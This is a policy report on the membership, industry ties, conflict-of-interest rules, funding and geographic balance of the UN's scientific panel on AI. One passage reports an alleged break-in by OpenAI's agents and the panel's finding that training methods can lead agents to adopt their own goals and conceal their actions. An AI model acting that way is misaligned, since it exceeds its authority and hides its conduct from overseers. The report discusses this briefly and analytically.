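The first panel's technical expertise did not guarantee foresight either. Its members deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Two years after their report, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". Five years after that, governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of general-purpose AI. Social scientists might well have made the same mistake. The panel's weakness may have been that it had too few people with unfashionable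 expectations, rather than too few disciplines.

### How often safety and ethics researchers write together

Co-authorship is one way to measure the distance between schools of thought. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. Most of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or safety.

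A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The researchers then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one school.

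This figure appears to leave out about half of the authors. Roytburg and Miller also give separate in-group shares of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For every 100 ties between the two groups, those shares imply about 277 ties among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

Among people who have published only on safety or only on ethics, about four-fifths of collaborations stay within one school. The three figures match exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record. Those people make up 51% of the network, so the figures do not show that four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one school.

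The 83% share of ties within a school means little without a comparison to chance. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of race and gender among computer scientists who write together, makes this kind of comparison by calculating how many same-group ties random mixing would produce. The safety and ethics network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If all of them had the same number of co-authors and chose them at random, about 51% of their ties would stay within a school, so 83% is a real separation. Roytburg and Miller's statistical tests also make chance an unlikely explanation.

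Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the safety and ethics schools depends on a few individuals has weaker support. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in the network having a great many co-authors, not from the division between schools.

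The study covers only conferences, most of them in computer science, so it would miss a sociologist who publishes in journals or someone like Livingstone who writes books. It mainly shows that researchers who publish at computing conferences are divided. A panel with 34 members from computing could therefore lean heavily towards either school, and a count by field would not show it.

### Testing a panel's network

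Baccini and Re developed a test for this kind of hidden imbalance. They studied three Italian panels that evaluated university research in economics, statistics and business. The board of the national evaluation agency appointed the first two panels directly, and the third was drawn by lottery from the applicants.

To run the test, the analyst first records the ties between panel members. Baccini and Re looked for members who had written papers together or shared a co-author, who had published in the same journals, or who had links to the same universities, research centres, newspapers or blogs. The analyst then looks for clusters of closely connected members and, finally, compares the result with a panel that nobody picked by hand. The comparison is needed because scholars in one field often know one another, and without a baseline no one can say how many ties are too many.

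| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Agency's board | Agency's board | Lottery |
| Members | 36 | 31 | 40 |
| Largest group connected through co-authors | 24 members | 13 members | 5 members |
| Largest cluster publishing in the same journals | 21 members | 17 members | 6 members |
| Share of possible ties through institutions or media that exist | 33% | 43% | 19% |

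The last row also includes the members' best-connected co-authors. Publication data were missing for three members of the third panel. On every measure, the panels the board chose were much more tightly connected. Of the 20 economists on the first panel, nine had helped found the same small ultra-liberal party, which a check on gender, university and field would not have revealed.

The agency had defended the first panel by pointing out that Italy's top economists all collaborate, so any eminent group will have many ties. Baccini and Re answer that the call for members was open worldwide, and that eminent scholars tend to favour people like themselves. The agency still has a point, because a board that chose members purely for their eminence could assemble a close-knit panel without meaning to favour any school.

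The comparison has other weaknesses. The lottery produced only one comparison panel, which may have been unusually scattered by chance. If it happened to include more statisticians or business scholars than the earlier panels, the mix of fields alone could explain some of the missing ties. Baccini and Re also had evidence only about who was on the panels, and lacked the confidential data needed to show that the connected panels made biased decisions.

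The UN could run a better version of this test because it has the more than 2,600 applications. It could randomly draw 1,000 hypothetical panels of 40 from the applicants who passed the expertise assessment, each matching the real panel's mix of regions, genders and fields. If the real panel had more ties between its members than 950 of these panels, the selectors would have reason to ask why. Outsiders cannot do this without the list of applicants.

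Some ties between members are already public. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, includes four of the 40 members: Anna Korhonen, Bernhard Schölkopf, Mennatallah El-Assady and Piotr Sankowski. Roytburg and Miller's bibliography lists five members (Bengio, Heidari, Ludermir, Ravindran and Schölkopf) as co-authors of the 2025 Safety Report. That report has dozens of authors, many of whom may never have worked together closely, so a sensible test would give co-authorship of it much less weight than co-authorship of a two-person paper.

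Baccini and Re suggest that selectors could go further and refuse to appoint two co-authors to the same panel. Taken literally, this rule would have allowed only one of those five onto the UN Panel. It would be more practical to run the test before making appointments and review the list in light of the result.

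## Independence from the AI industry

A test for shared co-authors would miss panel members who share an employer or depend on the same donor. Governments negotiating the UN Panel argued about their own influence but widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, according to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations. When Secretary-General Guterres presented the 40 names, he promised that all would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", as Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* reported.

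Yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US technology companies. Guterres's promise may still hold in a legal sense, because members serve in their personal capacity and do not represent their employers. But the companies still pay these four. The United Nations call described membership as "non-remunerated", so every member has to earn a living elsewhere.

### What counts as a tie

People who argue about a panel's links to industry often have different links in mind:

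- **Employment** is usually the strongest, because an employee who annoys a company can lose a promotion or a job.
- **Ownership** gives founders and shareholders a financial interest in a company's success, sometimes long after they stop working there.
- **Past employment** leaves people with knowledge, friends and habits of thought, but no boss to please.
- **Research funding** gives professors a reason not to offend a company that pays for their laboratories, even though a university pays their salaries.
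- **Philanthropic money from technology fortunes** is a looser tie, since the donor may no longer have any say in a company.
- **Reliance on company evidence** can affect a panel even if none of its members has any link to industry.

Whether a tie to the AI industry creates a conflict of interest depends on the question under discussion. Someone who works for Meta has an obvious conflict when a panel assesses Meta's models, but perhaps none when it assesses how hospitals use AI to read scans.

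### The UN Panel's ties

The totals below are this report's own rough count, based on the biographies published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Each row includes the members counted in the rows above it.

| Definition of an industry tie | Members it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main post at a US technology company | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) | 4 (10%) |
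| Current post at any other company | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Founder of, or partner in, an AI company | Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) | 10 (25%) |
| Past role in a technology company | Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) | 11 (27.5%) |

The share with industry ties nearly triples between the first row and the last. Oweke uses the narrowest definition and also counts four. That definition is reasonable for someone worried about the power of a few American companies, but it leaves out Neznamov, who has as much reason as Barral to consider his employer's wishes.

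Neznamov is also the member Ukraine objected to. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, Ukraine's representative said his links included "managing" a state-owned bank. His biography lists a narrower job, managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. Because the Russian state owns the bank, he has ties to both a company and a government, and a rule against either kind of tie would exclude him.

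The founders are harder to classify. Orús is chief scientific officer of the company he co-founded, so he probably has more of his own money at stake than a salaried researcher at Google DeepMind, but his company has far less to gain than DeepMind from a favourable sentence in a UN report. Alhanai's firm sells professional services in AI, and stricter rules might bring it more clients. Dramé advises governments and international organisations, so her possible conflict of interest involves the readers of the panel's reports more than the AI industry.

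Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company's computing business, and has directed a research laboratory in Zhejiang since 2023. His biography doesn't mention any Alibaba shares, but if he still owns some, he belongs in the ownership row.

Three other biographies hint at industry ties but are too vague to count. Lior Rokach has had "entrepreneurial impact", Haitao Song is known for "industrial transformation", and Leslie Teo serves on several boards. Including all three would raise the total to 14, or 35%. Even that could be too low, because few people would list their consulting work, shares or former employers in a two-sentence biography.

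These biographies rarely mention research funding. Tegawendé Bissyandé and Sankowski mention grants from the European Research Council, a public body, and Marivate's chair at the University of Pretoria is named after Absa, a South African bank. Nobody mentions a grant from an AI company. But researchers and charities can also receive industry money through public programmes, without dealing with a company. Kahl notes that the UK's Alignment Project, which gave a grant to Bengio's non-profit LawZero, raised its funds from government, industry and philanthropic partners.

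### Should company scientists have seats?

The main argument for including company scientists is that they know things nobody else does. Morse and colleagues, who proposed a different design for the UN Panel in 2025, write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". Companies test their models for months before releasing them, and never release some of them. An outsider who has only read the published results may not know which tests a company ran but did not publish.

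This is of limited help to the UN Panel. Its members have to synthesise existing research, so they could not base a finding on something that only Barral had seen at work. She could not easily tell them about it either, since companies seldom let employees share confidential results and she serves in a personal capacity. None of the 40 biographies mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel has no current insider at either company.

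Company scientists can contribute judgement. Someone who has run safety tests at one company is better able to notice a weak test at another, or to ask a question that a company would prefer to avoid. How much a member can contribute depends on their job. Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI, and Savarese specialises in AI agents, so both work close to the risks that the panel assesses. Barral's biography emphasises health care, imaging and robotics. Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that develops AI with governments and non-profits, where he probably learns more about what AI can do for poorer countries than about Microsoft's most capable models.

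A ban on company employees would have removed Nickel, one of the few members whose biographies mention AI safety or alignment, and the UN would have had to find a replacement who knew the subject equally well.

Company scientists may lack independence even when they are honest. A researcher who has spent years at a company may sincerely share its view of which risks are realistic, and one who disagrees may face consequences for saying so. Oweke notes that some of the companies that employ panel members have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. These accusations are not proof, but a panel member who has seen a colleague's paper suppressed would not need to be told to be careful.

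The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. The UN Panel is especially vulnerable to such allegations because it has no power except its credibility. A government that disliked a finding about Google's models could point to Barral's job instead of answering the evidence.

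The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a stronger version of this case about the scientific panel that advises on enforcement of the EU's AI Act. According to ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, AI companies have spent years establishing think tanks and capturing academia to influence enforcers indirectly. ICCL concludes that the European Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts of interest on the panel and should avoid any appearance of them.

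But if companies have as much influence over universities as ICCL says, a ban on company employees would miss much of the problem. It would exclude Nickel but admit a professor whose laboratory depended entirely on a Meta grant. To address that kind of conflict, the Commission would have to review research funding case by case, which is a form of the active management that ICCL considers impossible. A ban on employees is still useful because it is clear and easy to enforce, but it can't be the only rule.

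### Designs between a ban and a free hand

The UN's cap of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit the total number of members from industry. In principle, the UN could have filled all 40 seats with company employees by taking two from each of 20 companies in 20 countries.

Morse and colleagues suggested three levels of access for industry. The core committee, which would write the annual report, would be closed to people with current ties to industry, but each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three such people. Companies would have their own advisory council, with seats for large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. A parallel council would represent civil society.

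Under Morse and colleagues' plan, people from industry could hold 15% to 20% of the seats in a working group, depending on its size. That is more than the share of UN Panel members who work for US technology companies (10%) and about the same as the share who work for any company (17.5%). The main difference is that they would have less authority. Barral and Nickel have the same formal standing as every other member of the UN Panel and share responsibility for the whole annual report. Under the plan, they could have helped draft a working group's text, but the core committee would have decided what to use.

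The advisory council would meet the core committee at least three times a year and comment on the draft report. Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more if they have regular meetings. That seems plausible for routine information, but a company with alarming test results would have the same reasons to withhold them at a scheduled meeting as elsewhere. The council could also add a footnote to the report if its members agreed unanimously. Such footnotes would be rare because the companies compete with one another, but readers would know whose opinion they were reading.

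The weakness of this design is that working groups do much of the work. Three people who know far more than their colleagues about how companies test their models could have disproportionate influence over a chapter, and a core committee without insiders might struggle to notice. Still, the design looks better for the UN Panel than either a ban or the present rules, because the panel would keep Nickel's knowledge of alignment and could leave the final wording to people with no employer in the industry. The panel may set up working groups as it likes, so it could adopt a version of this design immediately, without asking the General Assembly.

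### Declaring interests, publishing them and stepping aside

The UN General Assembly required members of the UN Panel to declare their interests but did not require anyone to publish the declarations, so the public may not be able to see them.

Other scientific bodies publish more. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares practice at the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU. The European Union (2025) set the rules for the AI Act's scientific panel.

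| Body | Do experts declare their interests? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Yes, when nominated and throughout the term | No duty to publish declarations |
| IPCC | Yes, to a standing committee | Individual declarations stay confidential |
| WHO | Yes | Members' interests, ahead of meetings and reports |
| European Medicines Agency | Yes | Each member's form, in a searchable database |
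| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Yes | Declarations should be public |

The IPCC and the UN Panel have similar entries in the last column, but the IPCC has a standing committee to review its authors' declarations. Resolution 79/325 does not create such a committee for the UN Panel or assign the review to anyone else.

The EU also goes beyond disclosure by saying that its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That standard would exclude the four employees of US technology companies and probably several of the founders. It might even exclude Teo, who works for a Singaporean research programme and leads its open-source language model. It evidently does not exclude Bengio, who sits on both the EU's panel and the UN's.

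The EU has a reason for strictness that the UN lacks. ICCL warned that AI companies would successfully challenge EU decisions if the panel advising on them were not impartial, as had recently happened in a pharmaceuticals case. The UN Panel does not make or advise on decisions that a company could overturn. This weakens the case for copying the EU's ban, but not the case for publishing declarations, because readers of a UN report still have to decide how far to trust it.

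Publishing a full declaration may reveal a person's savings or a spouse's job, and some good candidates might not accept that for an unpaid post. But the European Medicines Agency still finds experts, even though it publishes their declarations in a database. The UN could also publish less than the agency does, for example by naming each company in which a member has a financial interest without giving the amount.

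#### What happens after a declaration

A declaration of interests has little effect unless someone acts on it. In a November 2026 commentary, Kahl cites the UN Panel as a good example of this. He reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards "where necessary", including recusal. Four months earlier, Tucker and colleagues had criticised the same panel for publishing no declarations by individual members and called for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal.

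The two accounts are compatible, because Kahl describes a private check and Tucker and colleagues describe what the public can see. If Kahl is right, the UN did more than its resolution required. But "where necessary" could refer to one member or to 20, and readers cannot find out whether Nickel, for example, has agreed to stay out of passages on Meta.

Recusal is also harder to design than it sounds, because members' employers can have a stake in texts about other companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in its thematic brief of September 2026. If members only had to stay out of texts about their own employers, all 40 could have worked on the brief, since none lists a job at OpenAI. But Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI. Their employees might be happy to see a rival blamed for poor security and less happy to see the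 panel criticise training methods that the whole industry uses.

The panel's brief attributes the incident partly to a neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it describes current training methods as the graver concern because they can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. This is some evidence that company employees did not soften the text, or tried and failed. But it is only one document, and none of the panel's members work for the company it names.

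People outside the industry can also have an interest in such a finding. LawZero aims to develop AI that is safe by design, so its work would look more valuable if governments concluded that current training methods were dangerous. Bengio has said for years that they are, and that view may well be why he founded LawZero rather than a result of founding it. But Resolution 79/325 covers professional interests as well as financial ones, so a fair recusal policy would have to consider both his position and Barral's.

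If the panel excluded everyone with a possible interest, it might have nobody left who understood the subject. A more workable rule would let people with an interest supply knowledge but not decide on the wording. Nickel, for example, could explain to colleagues how companies train their agents, then leave the room while they settled the sentences that affect Meta. The panel could record this in a line at the end of the chapter.

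Without such a record, people will guess at motives from job titles. On the day the brief came out, Barral appeared at an event in New York as a member of the panel. A reporter asked her about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had claimed that developers think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had given a similar warning, so a suspicious listener could have thought Barral was speaking as an executive defending her employer.

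That would have been unfair on this occasion, because Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for technology companies, also criticised alarmist language at the event. Bengio said that people who shout invite others to shout back, and called for a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks. Barral's job therefore isn't needed to explain her answer, but it will be harder to rule out as an explanation when her co-chairs disagree with her.

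### Who pays for the UN Panel

The panel has costs even though its members are unpaid. Resolution 79/325 asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which means without a new budget. The resolution also encourages states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute, for instance by funding travel for people from developing countries. It does not bar AI companies from donating.

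No AI company has appeared on the panel's list of donors so far. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel named four donors, according to Tucker and colleagues: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions, or distinguish money from in-kind support. In-kind support could be substantial, since Spain had offered in February to host the panel's first in-person meeting.

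These omissions make it impossible to judge how much influence a donor might have. The panel might hesitate to displease the Omidyar Network Fund if the fund paid for most of its staff, but the fund would have little influence if it paid only for a few flights. Under the resolution, contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names without figures falls well short of that.

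Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. They also point out that the panel, awkwardly, gets its money from three rich countries and a technology fortune while warning in its report that a few rich countries and companies hold too much power over AI.

The contrast is real but not very damaging. Poor countries have less to give, and a panel that refused money from rich ones might be unable to pay for its African members to attend meetings. Money from a technology fortune is also a weaker tie than a salary from Microsoft, because no member's career depends on it. Even so, Tucker and colleagues sensibly propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular report.

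They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy aims. That office may also have to deal with the donors. If the panel's staff must raise money from people with an interest in its findings, that is a problem for the panel's independence even if the scientists never meet those people.

The critics also declare connections of their own. Dignum served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the panel. All five critics work in a research group at Umeå University in Sweden that receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has taken money from the Omidyar Network. Dignum's past role may give her a reason to want the panel to succeed or to follow her group's design more closely, but it does not affect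 the factual claims about what the report leaves out. The notes under the article name every funder but, like the panel's report, give no amounts.

#### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed. Its central allegation is that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

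The allegation is serious, but the headline alone doesn't make clear what the ties are. They could be through the panel's own budget, its members' employers, or grants for its members' research. The only private donor that Tucker and colleagues name is the Omidyar Network Fund, and Ahmed may be referring to a different one.

The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" is just as ambiguous. Officials might have been admitting that they had overlooked a conflict, or they might have meant that members had declared conflicts and the UN had dealt with them, which is what Kahl describes and what a disclosure system is for. If the UN published the declarations and any recusal agreements, readers could check Ahmed's allegation for themselves.

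### When the evidence comes from companies

Even a panel with no company employees and no private donors would have to use facts that companies supply. Tucker and colleagues think the UN Panel has handled this badly. In their view, the claims in its preliminary report about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. Yet the same report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

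"Close to developers" is a loose category. A score that a company reports for its own model deserves more suspicion than one from an outside group that ran the test itself, even if the company gave that group access. But the basic complaint is fair, because a panel that considers self-assessment a weakness should explain how it corrects for that weakness.

*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, by the security blogger flyingpenguin, says the UN report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on three sources for its claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model. Two are Anthropic web pages, and the third is a post by Mozilla, which took part in Glasswing, the Anthropic initiative announced on one of those pages. The blogger calls this a closed circle and complains that the panel cited nothing later than 7 April, although its report came out on 1 July.

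The blogger had been attacking these same sources since April and is hardly a neutral judge. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, because when a company first announces a model, only the company and its partners may have used it. That explanation is weaker here because the report appeared nearly three months later, and by then the panel could have looked for independent tests or said that it had found none.

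None of the rules on membership would have prevented this. No member lists a job at Anthropic, so neither a ban on company employees nor a complete set of declarations would have changed the Mythos box. Including someone from a rival company might even have helped, because that person would have had the knowledge and the motive to question Anthropic's claims.

The panel could reduce the problem by stating the source of each important claim. It could mark a result as the developer's own, as the work of a partner with privileged access, or as one that an independent group has repeated. Reviewers could then check whether the panel's confidence matched the source. A finding that rested only on a company's word might still belong in the report, particularly if it was alarming, since companies have less reason to invent bad news about their products. This reasoning needs care with AI, though, because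 calling a model dangerously capable also presents it as very capable, and a company may want the UN to repeat that claim.

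## Representation of the Global South

The companies whose evidence the panels use are mostly American or Chinese. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local conditions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) repeats a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Most of the 118 are in the Global South.

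### Three reasons for geographic balance

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, gives three arguments for involving more countries: equity, the need to understand how technology affects different communities, and the need for any regime to be global to work. All three can also be applied to expert panels, where they lead to different choices of members.

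The simplest argument for including the Global South is fairness to the people AI affects. At the UN in September 2026, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). On this view, seats should go to people who live with the consequences of AI, and countries with more people should have more seats. Fairness is a stronger argument for a seat in negotiations than for one on a scientific panel, because being exposed to a harm does not make someone an expert on it. But a panel also chooses which harms to examine, and people who suffer a harm have a fair claim to have it examined.

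Knowledge of local conditions is directly relevant to a scientific panel's work. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risks. Their organisation, the Eticas Foundation, found that the system in practice detected poverty and often scored children who were not in its training data. They also cite three academic audits of commercial services in India. These found that software with good results on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices, which the benchmark results alone would not have shown.

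If the aim is local knowledge, selectors should look at where candidates have worked and what they have studied, because nationality is only an indication of what they know. A foreigner who has audited software in Brazilian hospitals may know more about that software than a Brazilian who designs algorithms in California.

Even a well-chosen panellist may have little published evidence to cite. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Eticas finished its child-welfare audit in March 2020, but nobody has released the full report, so a panel that synthesises existing research can make little use of it.

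A panel member who knows the region can warn colleagues that a lack of studies does not mean a lack of harm, and can look for evidence outside the journals. In Buenos Aires, for example, it took a lawsuit to reveal that a facial-recognition system for catching fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

The last reason is that governments may be more willing to accept findings from a panel that includes their own scientists. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says governments grant legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national contexts. This reason favours people governments recognise as their own, so their nationality and official nominations matter more than where they work. It could also lead selectors to pass over a country's best-informed critic.

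There is little evidence yet on whether geographic balance makes governments accept a panel's findings. Mexico's representative praised the UN Panel's "solid balance" of perspectives when the General Assembly appointed it, according to the United Nations, but he was commenting on its membership, not its findings. A harder test will be whether a government in the Global South accepts a finding from the panel that it dislikes.

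### The UN Panel by nationality and by workplace

The table uses the list of countries that Tandon used for IPCC authors. Read literally, the list includes Israel, Türkiye, South Korea and Singapore. Nationalities and workplaces come from the biographies published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| Region of nationality | Members | Work in the Global South | Work in Europe or North America | Both, or not stated |
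|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Asia without Japan | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Of the 40 members, 23 (57.5%) are nationals of Global South countries, and between 12 (30%) and 17 (42.5%) mainly work in one. The range is due to five people whose main workplace is unclear. Ressa co-founded a news site in the Philippines and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The biographies of Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song, Awa Bousso Dramé and Bilal Mateen do not say where they work now.

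Which countries count as the Global South matters almost as much. Galdon Clavell and Magaard include only Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and leave out China, South Korea and the Middle East. On their list, the panel has 16 members from the Global South by nationality (40%) and between seven and 11 by workplace. A supporter of the panel can accurately say that most of its members come from the Global South by using a broader list and counting nationality, while a critic can use the narrower list to say that fewer than a fifth certainly work there.

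Half of the African members work on other continents. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor at the University of Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zurich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada. Only three African members clearly work in Africa, according to their biographies: Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya.

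The IPCC has a similar but probably smaller gap between citizenship and place of work, since half of its current authors are citizens of Global South countries and 42% work in one. The UN Panel would match that 42% only if all five members whose main workplace is uncertain worked mainly in the Global South.

Working in a region is an imperfect sign of local knowledge. Tuka Alhanai works in the United Arab Emirates, but at New York University's campus there. Marivate's biography is stronger evidence, because he co-founded Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba, which it describes as advancing "AI for Africans by Africans".

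### What the limit of two per nationality does

Only the United States, China and Germany have reached the limit of two members per nationality. Without the limit, selectors who looked mainly at publications could easily have given a large share of the seats to American and Chinese candidates.

The limit does not apply to where people work. Besides the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, six members have posts at universities in the United States:

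- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) and Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia) at Princeton;
- Hoda Heidari (Iran) at Carnegie Mellon;
- Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) at Washington University in St. Louis;
- Silvio Savarese (Italy) at Stanford;
- Maria Ressa (Philippines) at Columbia.

That makes eight people at American universities, or a fifth of the panel. Three more (Tadesse, Joëlle Barral and Maximilian Nickel) work for American technology companies, and Alhanai works for an American university abroad, so at least 12 of the 40 have an American employer. The biographies list no foreigner at a Chinese institution. The same rule therefore limits China to about two members by either nationality or workplace, while the United States has two by nationality and at least eight by workplace.

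Working in the United States is more likely to affect what these members know than whether they defend US policy. People who work in the same country tend to read the same journals, apply to the same funders and see the same AI products in use. Working there doesn't mean that they speak for the US government, which voted against the whole list, and a Latvian professor at Princeton has no obvious reason to defend American policy.

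The limit is also the same for every state, regardless of size. India and Saint Kitts and Nevis have the same maximum, and each currently has one member. This suits a panel that needs many governments to accept its findings, but it is hard to justify as fair to the people affected, because far more of them live in India.

*UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) argues that the limits on nationality and affiliation may exclude "world-class talent", especially people with two nationalities or several institutional ties. It also argues that the limits leave powerful states room to influence appointments quietly. The resolution doesn't say how to count someone with both an American and a Kenyan passport, who might lose a seat because two other Americans were already on the list, or gain one as a Kenyan.

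The limit of two members per country probably did little to reduce the panel's expertise. Judging by the final list, it can have excluded only Americans, Chinese and Germans. Some of them may have been better researchers than people who got seats, but the panel already had two members from each of those countries and may consult outside experts informally. Replacing the only member from Uganda with a third American, a specialist in large language models, would have made sense only if the American contributed more.

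### Advice and drafting in the Safety Report

The Safety Report sets no nationality limits, and its two main groups of contributors come from very different places. The table applies both lists of countries to the 2026 edition, using the nominating states and the institutions named by Bengio and colleagues.

| Role | Global South, Tandon's list | Global South, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's list |
|---|---|---|
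| States that nominate to the Expert Advisory Panel | 16 of 29 (55%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Senior advisers, by workplace | 4 of 24 (17%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Writers, by workplace | 1 of 33 (3%) | 0 of 33 |

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, is the only writer who lists a recognisable institution in the Global South. No writer lists one in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The contributor list does not give nationalities, so some of the other writers may be citizens of Global South countries, and a few are independent or work for organisations whose location is not clear from their names.

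Most of the state nominees on the broader list come from the Global South, but almost none of the writers do. These nominees comment on drafts, while people at institutions in Europe and North America decide what goes into them. Reviewers from civil society, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, also only comment.

The Global South's low representation among the writers is more likely due to the lack of an open call than to a shortage of qualified people. In July 2025, the UK government listed only four members of the Expert Advisory Panel as professors or academics, the nominees of Brazil, Chile, China and India. These four seem at least as well prepared to draft a scientific text as the officials many richer countries sent.

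The UK government expects members of the advisory panel to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. That fits a panel whose purpose is to get governments to accept the report. It does much less to bring local knowledge into the report, because a nominee from Kenya who sees a finished draft can more easily correct a sentence about Africa than add a missing topic.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing and data is essential. The foreword gave India's government a prominent place to state its priorities, but the minister had no part in assessing the evidence.

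### What governments and researchers ask for

Governments in the Global South want different things from a panel. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, in the debate of 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations summary, its representative called for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping global AI governance, and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the panel. This argument is mostly about fairness, and concerns the whole system of governance more than any single seat on the panel.

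China was more interested in the panel's output. It urged the members to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The panel published a brief on the subject in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, says the members found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. The panel's brief cannot simply be credited to China, because the panel's work was already expected to inform capacity-building under Resolution 79/325.

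China is also an unusual choice to represent countries that lack AI. It has 15% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, so in computing power it is closer to the United States than to Burkina Faso. A Chinese panel member may know a lot about training large models but very little about using them in a clinic with unreliable electricity.

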